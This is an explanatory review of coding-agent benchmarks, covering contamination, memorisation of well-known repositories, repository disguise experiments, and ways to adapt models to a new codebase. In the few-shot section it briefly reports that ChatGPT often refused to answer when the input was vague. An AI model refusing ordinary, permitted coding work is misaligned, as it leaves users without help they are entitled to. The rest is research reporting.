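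GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the DeepSWE tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. On the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, whose solutions are on GitHub, the developers reported 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the DeepSWE tasks even though their solutions are unpublished and need about 5.5 times as much code. This shows that a new task in an old repository isn't always harder for a model. However, the agents and the tests differed, so publication may still affect scores.

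Researchers looking for unseen repositories by date would have to choose ones started after the model's training cutoff and leave out forks and rewrites of older projects. New repositories tend to be small and have few recorded issues, so a fair comparison would also need older repositories of similar size.

### Copyleft and private code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, used licences and secrecy instead of dates. The benchmark comes from Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations, and has three sets:

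| Set | Repositories | Tasks | Code | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 | 731 | Open source, copyleft licence | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 12 | 858 | Open source, copyleft licence | Neither |
| Commercial | 18 | 276 | Private, bought from startups | Scores only |

The researchers built each task from two consecutive commits that together resolved an issue or added a feature. The agent starts from the older commit, and the tests come from the newer one. Engineers set up the software, removed unsuitable tests and wrote a description with any details that the tests required. The researchers left out very small changes, and the average solution edits 107.4 lines in 4.1 files.

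A copyleft licence such as the GPL generally requires people who distribute a modified version of the code to release their source code under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter companies from training commercial models on the code. But the code is still public, so the licence doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't trained on it. The C# network of Allamanis and colleagues, for example, was trained partly on GPL-licensed projects. Other repositories may also contain copies of copyleft files under different licences.

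Private code is better protected, but outsiders cannot check the tasks, and a startup's repository may contain copies of public libraries. Testing can also expose the code, because the agent sends parts of it to the company that runs the model. Deng and colleagues analyzed only the public set in detail, to avoid leaking the commercial one.

#### Public and commercial scores

A fair comparison of scores on *SWE-Bench Pro*'s public and commercial tasks needs the same agent and the same limits. Morph lists Claude Sonnet 4's 2025 scores as 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the commercial ones, but the public score comes from a run with no cost limit. In another public run, with at most 50 turns and $2 per task, the model solved 17.6%. The commercial scores appear to come from runs with the same limits, since Scale Labs' leaderboard compares them with limited public runs. If so, the gap is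 8.5 points instead of 33.6.

The table includes only models with comparable runs on both sets. The 2025 scores come from the limited runs. For 2026, the public scores come from Scale's leaderboard and the commercial scores from Morph's copy of Scale's private leaderboard, as of September. All the 2026 runs used mini-swe-agent.

| Model | Year | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Gap (points) | Relative drop |
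|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 25% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 2026 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 | 27% |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 2026 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 | 9% |

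Every model did worse on the commercial set than on the public one. The relative drops were mostly smaller in 2026, when the models solved far more tasks on both sets. The models' ranking also differed between the sets, as GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on public code but trailed it by 3.7 on commercial code.

The strongest current models are missing from this comparison. Anthropic reported 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, but Morph lists no commercial score for it.

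The gaps are also uncertain. Even if all tasks were independent, each 2026 gap would have a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so Claude Opus 4.6's gap of 4.8 points could be due to chance. Tasks from the same repository are related, which widens the margins. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, they would grow to about 11 points, and only GPT-5.4's gap would clearly differ from zero. All the models did worse, but this adds little evidence because they attempted the same tasks. If the 18 startup repositories happen to be harder than the 11 public ones, every model will lose points.

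### Is private or recent code simply harder?

Scale has given two explanations for the lower commercial scores, and the scores are consistent with both. Deng and colleagues wrote that the scores highlight how difficult enterprise codebases are to navigate. On its leaderboard, Scale presents them as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise to unseen code.

Repositories differ enough in difficulty to produce such gaps. In some repositories in the public set, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models solved more than half. Replacing one or two repositories could therefore change the average by several points.

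The public and commercial sets may also differ in how many of their tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, for example because the tests require details that the description leaves out. After this audit, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It did not audit the commercial tasks, so the gap in scores could be too large, if they have more faults than the public ones, or too small, if they have fewer. Some public task environments also included the repository's later history, where an agent could find the fix without having trained on it.

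Claude Opus 4.6's scores show how much the type of task matters. The model solved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified, 51.9% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and 47.1% of its commercial ones. The larger drop, 28.9 points, is between two sets of public code. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks need much larger changes and involve several programming languages, so lower scores there are not evidence that the code was unfamiliar to the model.

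A test controls for difficulty better if it changes how a repository looks but keeps the task the same. When Chen and colleagues disguised the names, layout and some of the code, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified but stayed at 17.3% on the recent tasks. Familiarity therefore probably explains part of the 29.5-point gap between the two benchmarks. But 18.3 points remained after the disguise, so either the recent tasks were harder or the model still benefited from familiarity with the older repositories.

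Scale's held-out set could provide another check. Its repositories have the same kind of licence as the public ones, but its tasks have never been published. A model that did much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones might have trained on the public tasks or their solutions. The comparison would not measure the effect of an unseen repository, because the code in both sets is public. Scale does not plan to put the held-out scores on its public leaderboards.

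The most direct test would be a mixed-to-test comparison, but with a large language model this would mean paying for a second pre-training run.

A cheaper option is to compare two existing models with different training cutoffs. Suppose a repository becomes public in March, and researchers collect tasks from it in July. Model A's training data end in January and model B's end in June, so only B can have trained on the repository, and neither can have trained on the fixes. The researchers also collect July tasks from older repositories that both models have seen:

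| Model | Older repositories | Repository published in March |
|---|---|---|
| A, cutoff in January | 50% | 40% |
| B, cutoff in June | 55% | 55% |

Model B is 5 points better on the older repositories and 15 points better on the new one. The new repository's difficulty alone can't explain the extra 10 points, because both models attempted the same tasks. Another difference between the models could explain them, such as B being better at the new repository's programming language. Researchers would need to test several pairs of models on many new repositories before attributing the difference to exposure.

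## Do coding agents rely on remembering well-known repositories?

Coding agents rely on memory to some extent. Language models can often name files in well-known repositories, and sometimes quote bug fixes, without opening any code. When researchers disguised such repositories in a 2026 experiment, four agents solved 8% to 25% fewer tasks and needed far more steps.

A coding agent is a language model that works on a repository in a loop. The model issues a command, such as a text search, an edit or a test run. A program runs it in a copy of the repository, and the model reads the result before issuing the next command. Most research on agents' memory of repositories uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which the agent does not see the tests that check its changes.

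Coding agents can score higher on these tasks by remembering a repository's layout and names, which helps with every issue in it. They can also score higher by remembering the fix for a particular issue, which is contamination and helps only with that issue.

Successful agents often go almost directly to the code they need to change. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and at most three in 88.0%. The model could remember the repository, but an issue may also name the faulty function, which a text search then finds in seconds.

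### Naming the faulty file without opening it

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not search for the answer because they had no access to the code or to a list of files. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the real fix had changed.

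The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column leaves out issues whose text contains a file path or an import statement, since either could reveal the answer.

| Source of the issues | Issues | OpenAI o3 | Average of ten models | Average without paths in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 59 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
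| Seven other popular repositories | 245 | 55 | 50.4 | 37.4 |

SWE-bench Verified's repositories contain an average of 764 Python files per task, so guessing the right file at random would almost never succeed. The models must have learned a good deal about how these repositories are organised.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised benchmark tasks and the 12 repositories behind them. Their results support the claim about tasks better than the claim about repositories. Average accuracy was 17 points lower on newer issues from the same repositories than on the benchmark tasks, but it did not fall further on issues from other repositories. However, the paper's text gives a range of 50% to 68% for the newer issues, while its chart, the source of the table, shows 43% to 59%. If the text is right, accuracy also depends on which repositories the issues come from.

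The seven other repositories include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are almost certainly in the models' training data too, so they don't test the models on unseen code. An accuracy of about 50% on them suggests that the models have learned the layout of many popular repositories, not only those in SWE-bench.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue text and the rest of the file. The researchers then measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer appeared in the real fixed code. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on issues from other repositories. Again, most of the drop came between older and newer issues from the same repositories.

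Claude Opus 4 also reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks when given only the code before that passage. Liang and colleagues report no such figure for other repositories, so it is unclear how many of these passages were easy to guess.

### Quoting the fix

In February 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for no longer using SWE-bench Verified, one of which was faulty tasks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name that does not appear in the issue.

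The other reason was contamination, which the faulty tasks helped to expose. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the correct suggestion that Django had added it around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 rounds. All three reproduced fixes or details of the issue text for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for a Django username check, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the real fixes and could have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce.

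Before their experiment with disguised repositories, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether models had already seen the tasks. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and human experts checked its answers for correct details that the prompt had not contained. Every model showed clear signs of having seen the task in more than 65% of cases, and recalled specific parts of the fix or the tests in more than 18%.

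### Do agents do better on code they remember?

A model that can recite a fix when asked may not use that memory when it works as an agent. Researchers have therefore compared how agents perform on tasks with more evidence of memory and on tasks with less.

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, asked agents to build 186 complete programs from written specifications. Each agent started with an empty folder and had no internet access. The specifications describe real public repositories, so an agent might write out the original code from memory. To detect this, the researchers compared every sequence of 12 tokens in the agent's code, G, with those in the original, R:

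overlap = |G ∩ R| / |G|

For example, a file of 100 tokens has 89 such sequences. If 60 tokens in a row match the original, 49 of the sequences match, which is an overlap of 55%.

| Model | Tasks with over 50% overlap | Tasks with over 75% overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 2 | 95% |
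| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| Eight other models | 0 | 0 | 11% to 33% |

An overlap of 98% is very hard to explain without memory. These repositories have a median of only 776 GitHub stars, so verbatim memory may not be limited to the most famous projects. Overlap also varies greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the third-highest success rate, but its overlap never exceeded 14%.

Success rates were not clearly higher on tasks with high overlap. On tasks with more than 50% overlap, the success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than on other tasks for Claude Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Claude Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Claude Opus 4.8. With only 24 to 30 such tasks per model, each difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so all three could be due to chance. A half-copied program can also still fail because of its other half, since it has to pass every hidden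 test.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found a clearer link between memory and scores on bug-fixing tasks. Their method estimates whether a fix was in a model's training data without access to that data. It first tests whether the model has seen the repository:

1. Find passages that the repository repeats, and in each one a word that is rare in other repositories and hard to guess from the code before it.
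2. Give the model the code up to that word and count a hit if any of its continuations contains the word.
3. Calculate how likely that many hits would be if the model had never seen the repository.

If an unfamiliar repository produces a hit with probability P₀, the chance of at least k hits in n attempts is

p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

If P₀ = 0.1, for instance, a model would get seven or more hits in 20 attempts by chance about 0.2% of the time, so seven hits would be strong evidence that it had seen the repository. The method then checks whether the fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff, and labels the task contaminated if both tests are positive.

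Removing contaminated tasks lowered the success rates of the top ten leaderboard entries on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% in relative terms. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues attribute to newer models generalising better. But success rates may also have fallen because the remaining tasks are harder. For a repository the model has seen, these are tasks whose fix came after the cutoff or whose code developers had since rewritten, and code that developers keep rewriting may be difficult to repair.

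### Disguising the repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues avoided comparing different tasks by disguising the repositories. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of change:

1. Issue text. A language model rewords the issue, and another checks that no requirement is missing.
2. Names. The system replaces the repository's own names for files, modules, classes, functions and variables.
3. Order. It shuffles the functions, classes and methods within a file, while keeping any order that the program needs in order to run.
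4. Code. An agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

The renaming is reversible and leaves the real files unchanged. The system splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently, so `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` can become `Ledger` in other names too. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the system searches the real code for `QuerySet` and translates the results before the agent reads them. The system does not rename Python's built-in names or those of outside libraries, because changing them would affect more than the repository.

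Reviewers compared 100 random tasks of each kind with the originals and confirmed that both versions described the same problem and gave equivalent information. For changes to order and code, the researchers also ran the repository's tests. They kept a disguised version only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed.

Each agent used the same simple software and attempted every task under three different disguises. The table shows the average percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

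| Model | Original | Issue text | Names | Order | Code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

The complete disguise lowered success by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, was measured on 300 tasks selected for the strongest evidence of leakage, so its drop on all 500 would probably be smaller.

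Renaming lowered scores the most in every model tested on the separate changes, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it accounted for the whole drop. Rewording the issue had no effect on two models and lowered the third's score by 2.0 points, so the agents did not depend much on recognising the original text. The changes to order and code lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, but the researchers applied them only to files or passages that the real fix touches, so most of the repository kept its original order and code.

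### Is a disguised repository simply harder?

New names could lower the score even if the model had no memory of Django, because `QuerySet` suggests what the class does, while `LedgerSuite` wrongly suggests accounting. In the renaming tests on CodeBERT, misleading names hurt performance more than meaningless ones, and they would probably also confuse a programmer new to Django.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether the disguise makes any repository harder to work on, using SWE-rebench issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. If it did, the model's success rate should have fallen on these issues too, but it stayed at 17.3%. The model took 8% more actions, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified, and read 22% more text, compared with 255% more.

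This is useful evidence that the disguise does not make every task much harder, but the test is small. It covers one model, which solved 19 of 110 tasks. The same model lost 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportion here would be only four or five tasks. If ten tasks switched between solved and unsolved, chance alone would typically move the total by about three, so the test could easily have missed a loss of four or five.

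The newer tasks were also much harder to begin with. GPT-5.4-mini solved only a few, and those may have been tasks where the issue points clearly to the faulty code, so new names would do little harm.

GPT-5.4-mini may also have trained on earlier versions of the code behind these 110 tasks. If so, disguising familiar names did not lower its success, which would suggest that the losses on SWE-bench Verified came more from remembered tasks than from familiarity with the repositories. But the repositories may have been too obscure for the model to know well. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that the additional work was greater in long-standing, widely used repositories, as expected if knowing a repository saves time searching it, but they give no figures for this comparison.

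A stronger control would apply the disguise to new issues from both famous repositories and repositories created after the training cutoff. The tasks would need to be easy enough for the agent to solve about half of them, so that a drop in its success rate would be visible.

### Answering questions about a repository

Memory also affects how well models explain code. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, asked four models questions about ten of the SWE-bench repositories under three conditions. The models had no access to the repository, access to the code without its comments and documentation, or access to everything. GPT-5.4 graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and specificity, on a combined scale from 0 to 1. The average scores were:

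| Questions | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from the code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 written from the documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The models had learned a lot about these repositories before reading them, especially about what the documentation covers. A sensible guess also earns points, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the models had memorized half the answers. Measuring how much memorization contributed would require running the same test on repositories that the models had never seen.

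Reading the code helped far more than having the documentation, and it made up for differences in what the models remembered. Without the repository, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.442 on the 528 questions and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.560. With the code, they scored 0.892 and 0.891. Claude had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues also used it to write the questions and reference answers.

Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, instead compared how models answered questions posted before and after their training cutoffs. They collected 1,318 questions about 134 Java projects from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow and tested two models from 2024 on 482 of the questions. Language models graded each answer from 1 to 10 against the one the questioner had accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 on the earlier questions and 5.44 on the later ones. GPT-4o's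 average fell from 6.97 to 5.97.

Some answers to the older questions were nearly word-for-word copies of the accepted answers, so memory probably contributed to the gap. But the later questions may also have been harder. Programmers increasingly ask chatbots instead, and the questions that still reach Stack Overflow may be those that chatbots answer badly.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a way to look up relevant parts of the repository, its score rose to 7.00 on the older questions and 5.68 on the later ones, so a gap remained. Code in the prompt can replace memory only if the system finds the right code and that code contains the answer. Alebachew and colleagues found that the models often struggled with questions about configuration, where the answer may depend on a user's own set-up.

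In SchrodingerRepo's version of this test, the agents could explore the repository. Disguising three repositories lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, but lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's only from 73.0 to 72.4. DeepSeek took 43% more actions on the disguised repositories, while GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more.

### What agents can do without the familiar names

The agents kept most of their success on SWE-bench Verified when the repositories were disguised. DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved 92% as many tasks as before, GPT-5.1 81%, GPT-5.4-mini 76% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 75%. These figures compare totals, so the agents did not necessarily solve the same tasks both times.

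The agents partly made up for the lost familiarity by searching more. Their average number of actions rose by between 62% and 116%. The two models that Chen, Yang and colleagues analysed in detail used more than 80% of their additional actions to explore the repository. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same fix. Agents could take at most 250 actions per task, so they may have lost some tasks because they ran out of actions before finishing.

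The disguise does not rule out all help from memory. Calls to outside libraries keep their names, and a model might recognise Django from the way the code works even if every class has a new name. The 75% to 92% is therefore probably higher than the agents would achieve with no memory of the repositories.

Stronger models may depend less on familiar names. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, replaced only the file paths with meaningless codes and asked four systems to find the faulty file for 193 issues from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. All four systems could read the code. The table shows how often their first choice was correct:

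| System | Model | Original paths | Meaningless paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that searches and reads files | GPT-4.1-mini | 142 | 92 |
| Agent that searches and reads files | gpt-6.1-sol | 188 | 188 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 143 | 131 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 135 | 0 |

The result depends on the agent software as well as the model. Agentless and Moatless both used GPT-4o, but Agentless chooses among paths before it reads any code, so it had no useful information for that choice when the paths were meaningless. Moatless relies more on searching the code and lost only 12 correct answers.

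A path such as `auth/login.py` helps even in a repository the model has never seen, so these losses don't directly measure memory. But gpt-6.1-sol's score did not change, so it did not need the original paths, whether or not it remembered them. It could still have recognised Django from a class name such as `QuerySet`, because the names inside the files stayed the same.

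## When is a seen repository the right test, and how can a model adapt to a new one?

A seen repository is the right test for a tool that will be trained on the codebase it will be used on. Programmers often work on one repository for years, and they care more about a tool's accuracy there than about its average over hundreds of others. They benefit from the tool's familiarity with their repository, so a test on unseen repositories would underestimate how well it works for them.

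Such a test is valid only if all the training code is older than the test code. LeClair and McMillan give the example of a programmer who asks for automatic comments at revision 75 of a project and later reaches revision 100. An experiment that simulates this should train only on revisions 1 to 74. Revisions 76 to 100 don't exist when the programmer asks, so no real tool could have learned from them.

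A random file-level split breaks this rule. In the `ledger` example, suppose the programmers write `remove_tax` in 2025 and then add calls to it in `invoice.py`. If the new version of `invoice.py` is in the training set, the model can learn the name from those calls and predict it correctly when tested on `tax.py`. A tool running while the programmers wrote `remove_tax` would have had no such calls to learn from.

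A model trained only on a project's older code still gets most of the benefit of knowing the project, at least in the comment-writing tests of Nie and colleagues. In those tests, removing recent code from the training data lowered scores far less than removing the whole project did.

### Fine-tuning on one project

Bogomolov, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models*, applied this rule to models that name Java methods. They prepared each project as follows:

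1. They listed the project's methods in the order in which programmers created them. A program that detects renamed and moved methods kept these from counting as new.
2. They found the point at which programmers had written about 80% of the methods, and used the project's code at that point for training.
3. They divided the later methods by date, with the earlier half for validation and the later half for testing.
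4. They removed validation and test methods that duplicated a training method.

This left 47 projects with at least 20 test methods each. The researchers compared three networks. The largest, CodeTransformer, has 108 million parameters and had already trained on more than 15 million methods. The F1 scores below are averages for the 26 projects with at least 100 test methods. The last column gives the number of projects, out of all 47, in which fine-tuning made the network clearly better, clearly worse or neither.

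| Network | Trained on other projects | Trained on the test project only | Trained on other projects, then fine-tuned on the test project | Better / worse / neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTransformer | 40.9 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 34 / 2 / 11 |
| Code2Seq | 34.5 | 30.8 | 40.2 | 26 / 1 / 20 |
| TreeLSTM | 26.6 | 15.4 | 29.2 | 18 / 6 / 23 |

CodeTransformer gained the most from fine-tuning, so the project's own code was still useful after extensive training on other code. The model even did about as well when trained only on the test project as when trained on millions of methods from other projects.

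Some of the improvement came from learning naming conventions. In the project `gocd`, most test methods have names beginning with "should". Before fine-tuning, CodeTransformer recognised these methods as tests but proposed names beginning with "test". These methods accounted for about 60% of the improved names in that project. Across all projects, about a third of CodeTransformer's improvements were on methods whose exact name was already in the fine-tuning data, and the rest required a name that was not in that data.

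### New methods are harder to name

Bogomolov and colleagues also found that ordinary tests make method naming look too easy. Most datasets contain a snapshot of each project, in which old and new methods are mixed. The researchers took the networks that had trained only on other projects and tested them on both the snapshots and the methods that programmers added later:

| Network | F1 on methods in the snapshot | F1 on later methods | Drop (points) |
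|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTransformer | 48.5 | 40.9 | 7.6 |
| Code2Seq | 47.1 | 34.8 | 12.3 |
| TreeLSTM | 38.5 | 26.9 | 11.6 |

The networks had not trained on either group of methods, so familiarity with the project cannot explain the drop. Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers removed later methods that matched an older one. Many of these were simple getters and setters, which are easy to name.

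Whatever the cause, CodeTransformer needed fine-tuning to score 47.6 on new methods, which is still slightly below its snapshot score without fine-tuning. The age of the code also affects comparisons between seen and unseen repositories. If the seen test uses only new methods and the unseen test uses whole snapshots, the gap will look too small.

### Training a model to ignore differences between repositories

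For a repository that supplied no training code, one idea is to train the model to rely only on patterns that hold everywhere. Koh and colleagues tried three methods of this kind on their repository-level split of Py150. Standard training minimises the average loss over all the training code. The alternatives also use the label that records which repository each file came from:

- CORAL adds a penalty when the model's internal features have different means or covariances in different repositories.
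- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) adds a penalty when the best linear classifier on top of those features differs between repositories.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on the repository with the highest loss. In symbols, it chooses the parameters θ that minimise max_d L_d(θ), where L_d is the loss on repository d.

All three methods made the model worse in unseen repositories. It correctly completed 67.9% of method and class names after standard training, 65.9% with either CORAL or Group DRO, and 64.3% with IRM. Scores varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Poor settings are also unlikely to be the main reason, because the researchers tuned the penalties on other unseen repositories.

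Koh and colleagues point out that CORAL and Group DRO were designed for somewhat different problems. The approach may also suit code completion poorly, because the right name after `tax.` differs between repositories, and features that identify the repository help a model choose it. Penalizing those features could discard useful information, and it cannot supply the names that are defined only in a new repository.

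### Tuning on a few examples

A few examples from the new repository can help a lot, depending on the task. Arakelyan, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, grouped JavaScript functions by organisation, repository and folder. They gave each model eight examples, either from the same group as the test functions or from elsewhere. CodeT5 used the examples for fine-tuning, while Codex and ChatGPT received them in the prompt. These are the results for the 15 test repositories, with BLEU for summaries and CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code, for generated functions:

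| Model | Summaries, examples from elsewhere | Summaries, examples from the repository | Functions, examples from elsewhere | Functions, examples from the repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 4.4 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| Codex | 6.8 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 24.6 |
| ChatGPT | 6.6 | 9.2 | 13.2 | 15.8 |

Both conditions used the same number of examples, so the difference comes from the source of the examples rather than from practice at the task. For CodeT5 and Codex, summaries improved more than generated functions, probably because eight comments are enough to show a team's usual phrasing. ChatGPT improved less, partly because it often refused to answer when the input was vague.

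A new repository may not have any commented functions to use as examples. Arakelyan and colleagues therefore searched other repositories for the examples most similar to each test input. With eight of these in the prompt, Codex scored about 21.5 on summaries and 28.4 on generated functions. Both scores are higher than with eight random examples from the test repository. Similar examples from the test repository might have worked better still.

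The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of CodeT5 for each repository, using four retrieved examples per test function. The copies averaged about 23.1 on summaries, compared with 18.6 for a single model tuned on the examples for all the repositories together. For generating functions, the single model did just as well as the separate copies, scoring 29.4.

Retrieved examples helped less when the test functions came from a different dataset, even though that dataset was also collected from GitHub. The method may therefore depend on finding very close matches, some of which could be copied code.

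### Retrieving the repository's own code

A tool can also search the new repository and put relevant passages in the prompt, without changing the code model's weights. This serves the same purpose as the cache in an n-gram model.

*A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (2025) tests this approach on 1,669 internal repositories of the messaging app WeChat, using 26 open models of 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Because the code is private, the models are unlikely to have trained on it. Searching by identifier helped, but searching for passages similar to the unfinished code helped more.

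The best results came from combining two kinds of similarity search. The first, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so a passage that shares a rare coined name such as `add_tax` with the query ranks highly. The second compares embeddings, which can match passages that do similar things under different names.

*RAG or Fine-tuning?* (Wang, 2025) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on more than 160,000 internal C++ files from Tencent. Retrieval gave more accurate completions than fine-tuning, and combining them was better than using either alone. The two methods therefore seem to supply partly different information. For example, fine-tuning could teach general habits that affect every line, while retrieval finds the exact function the current line needs.

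### Coding agents that specialise in one repository

Researchers have recently fine-tuned coding agents on single repositories, using trajectories as training data. A trajectory is a record of an agent's commands, their results and its final change to the code.

*SWE-smith* (2025) describes an experiment that follows the revision-75 rule. The researchers took a version of the mathematics library SymPy from just before 2022, had a program insert bugs, and collected 700 trajectories in which a stronger model fixed them. They then tested models on 22 SymPy issues from 2022 or later. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 21.2% of them after training on SymPy, compared with 13.6% after training on 700 trajectories from 100 repositories. A 32-billion-parameter agent improved from 33.3% to 42.4% with additional SymPy training. Both models became slightly worse on other repositories. Each improvement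 amounts to only about two more of the 22 issues solved, so the evidence is weak.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, used a method that needs no working tests, which makes it easier to apply to a private repository. A teacher model receives a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction to fix some type of problem related to it. It changes the code and writes a description of the change. The teacher then starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change. If P₁ is the set of changed lines in the first attempt and P₂ the set in the second, the match is

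r = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁|

The researchers kept second attempts with r of at least 0.5 and added a selection of first attempts. For each repository, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 trajectories, at a cost of about $1,300. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved:

| Model and training data | Django (231 issues) | SymPy (75 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on many repositories | 45.6 | 48.9 |
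| Trained on the test repository, unfiltered | 49.9 | 46.7 |
| Trained on the test repository, best filter | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| Teacher | 51.2 | 48.9 |

With the best filter, the specialised models matched their much larger teacher on Django and SymPy. On the documentation tool Sphinx, the specialised model solved 37.1% and the teacher 43.5%. Shen and colleagues argue that a small model can match its teacher because its weights store knowledge of the repository, while the teacher has to read the code.

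The evidence for this is better for Django than for SymPy. Training on Django beat general training under all three settings tested, while training on SymPy did so under only one. The best filter differed between repositories, and the published scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the highest of the three settings on the same test issues.

The experiment also breaks the revision-75 rule. Its training code came from five versions of each repository, spread over the whole period of the test issues. The training tasks were not based on those issues, but the later versions already contained the fixes for many of them. The repositories are also famous, so the original model had almost certainly seen them in pre-training, and training on a private repository might help more or less than it did here.

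#### Written memory

An agent can also store what it learns about a repository as text. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt 24 past changes to a private repository. After each attempt, the agent compared its work with the programmers' real change and updated a document of conventions, internal functions and design rules. It then used the document on seven later tasks.

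The researchers built the document in four ways. On average, the overlap between the files the agent changed and those the programmers changed was 78% with the document and 68% without it. The largest difference was 19 points, but the agent without the document scored from 61% to 72% on the same seven tasks. That agent was the same each time, so up to 11 points can come from chance. In a closer comparison of one version, two language models rated the logic of the changes higher with the document but the coding style slightly higher without it. The document therefore seems to have helped the agent find the right files to change more than it helped it match the team's coding style.

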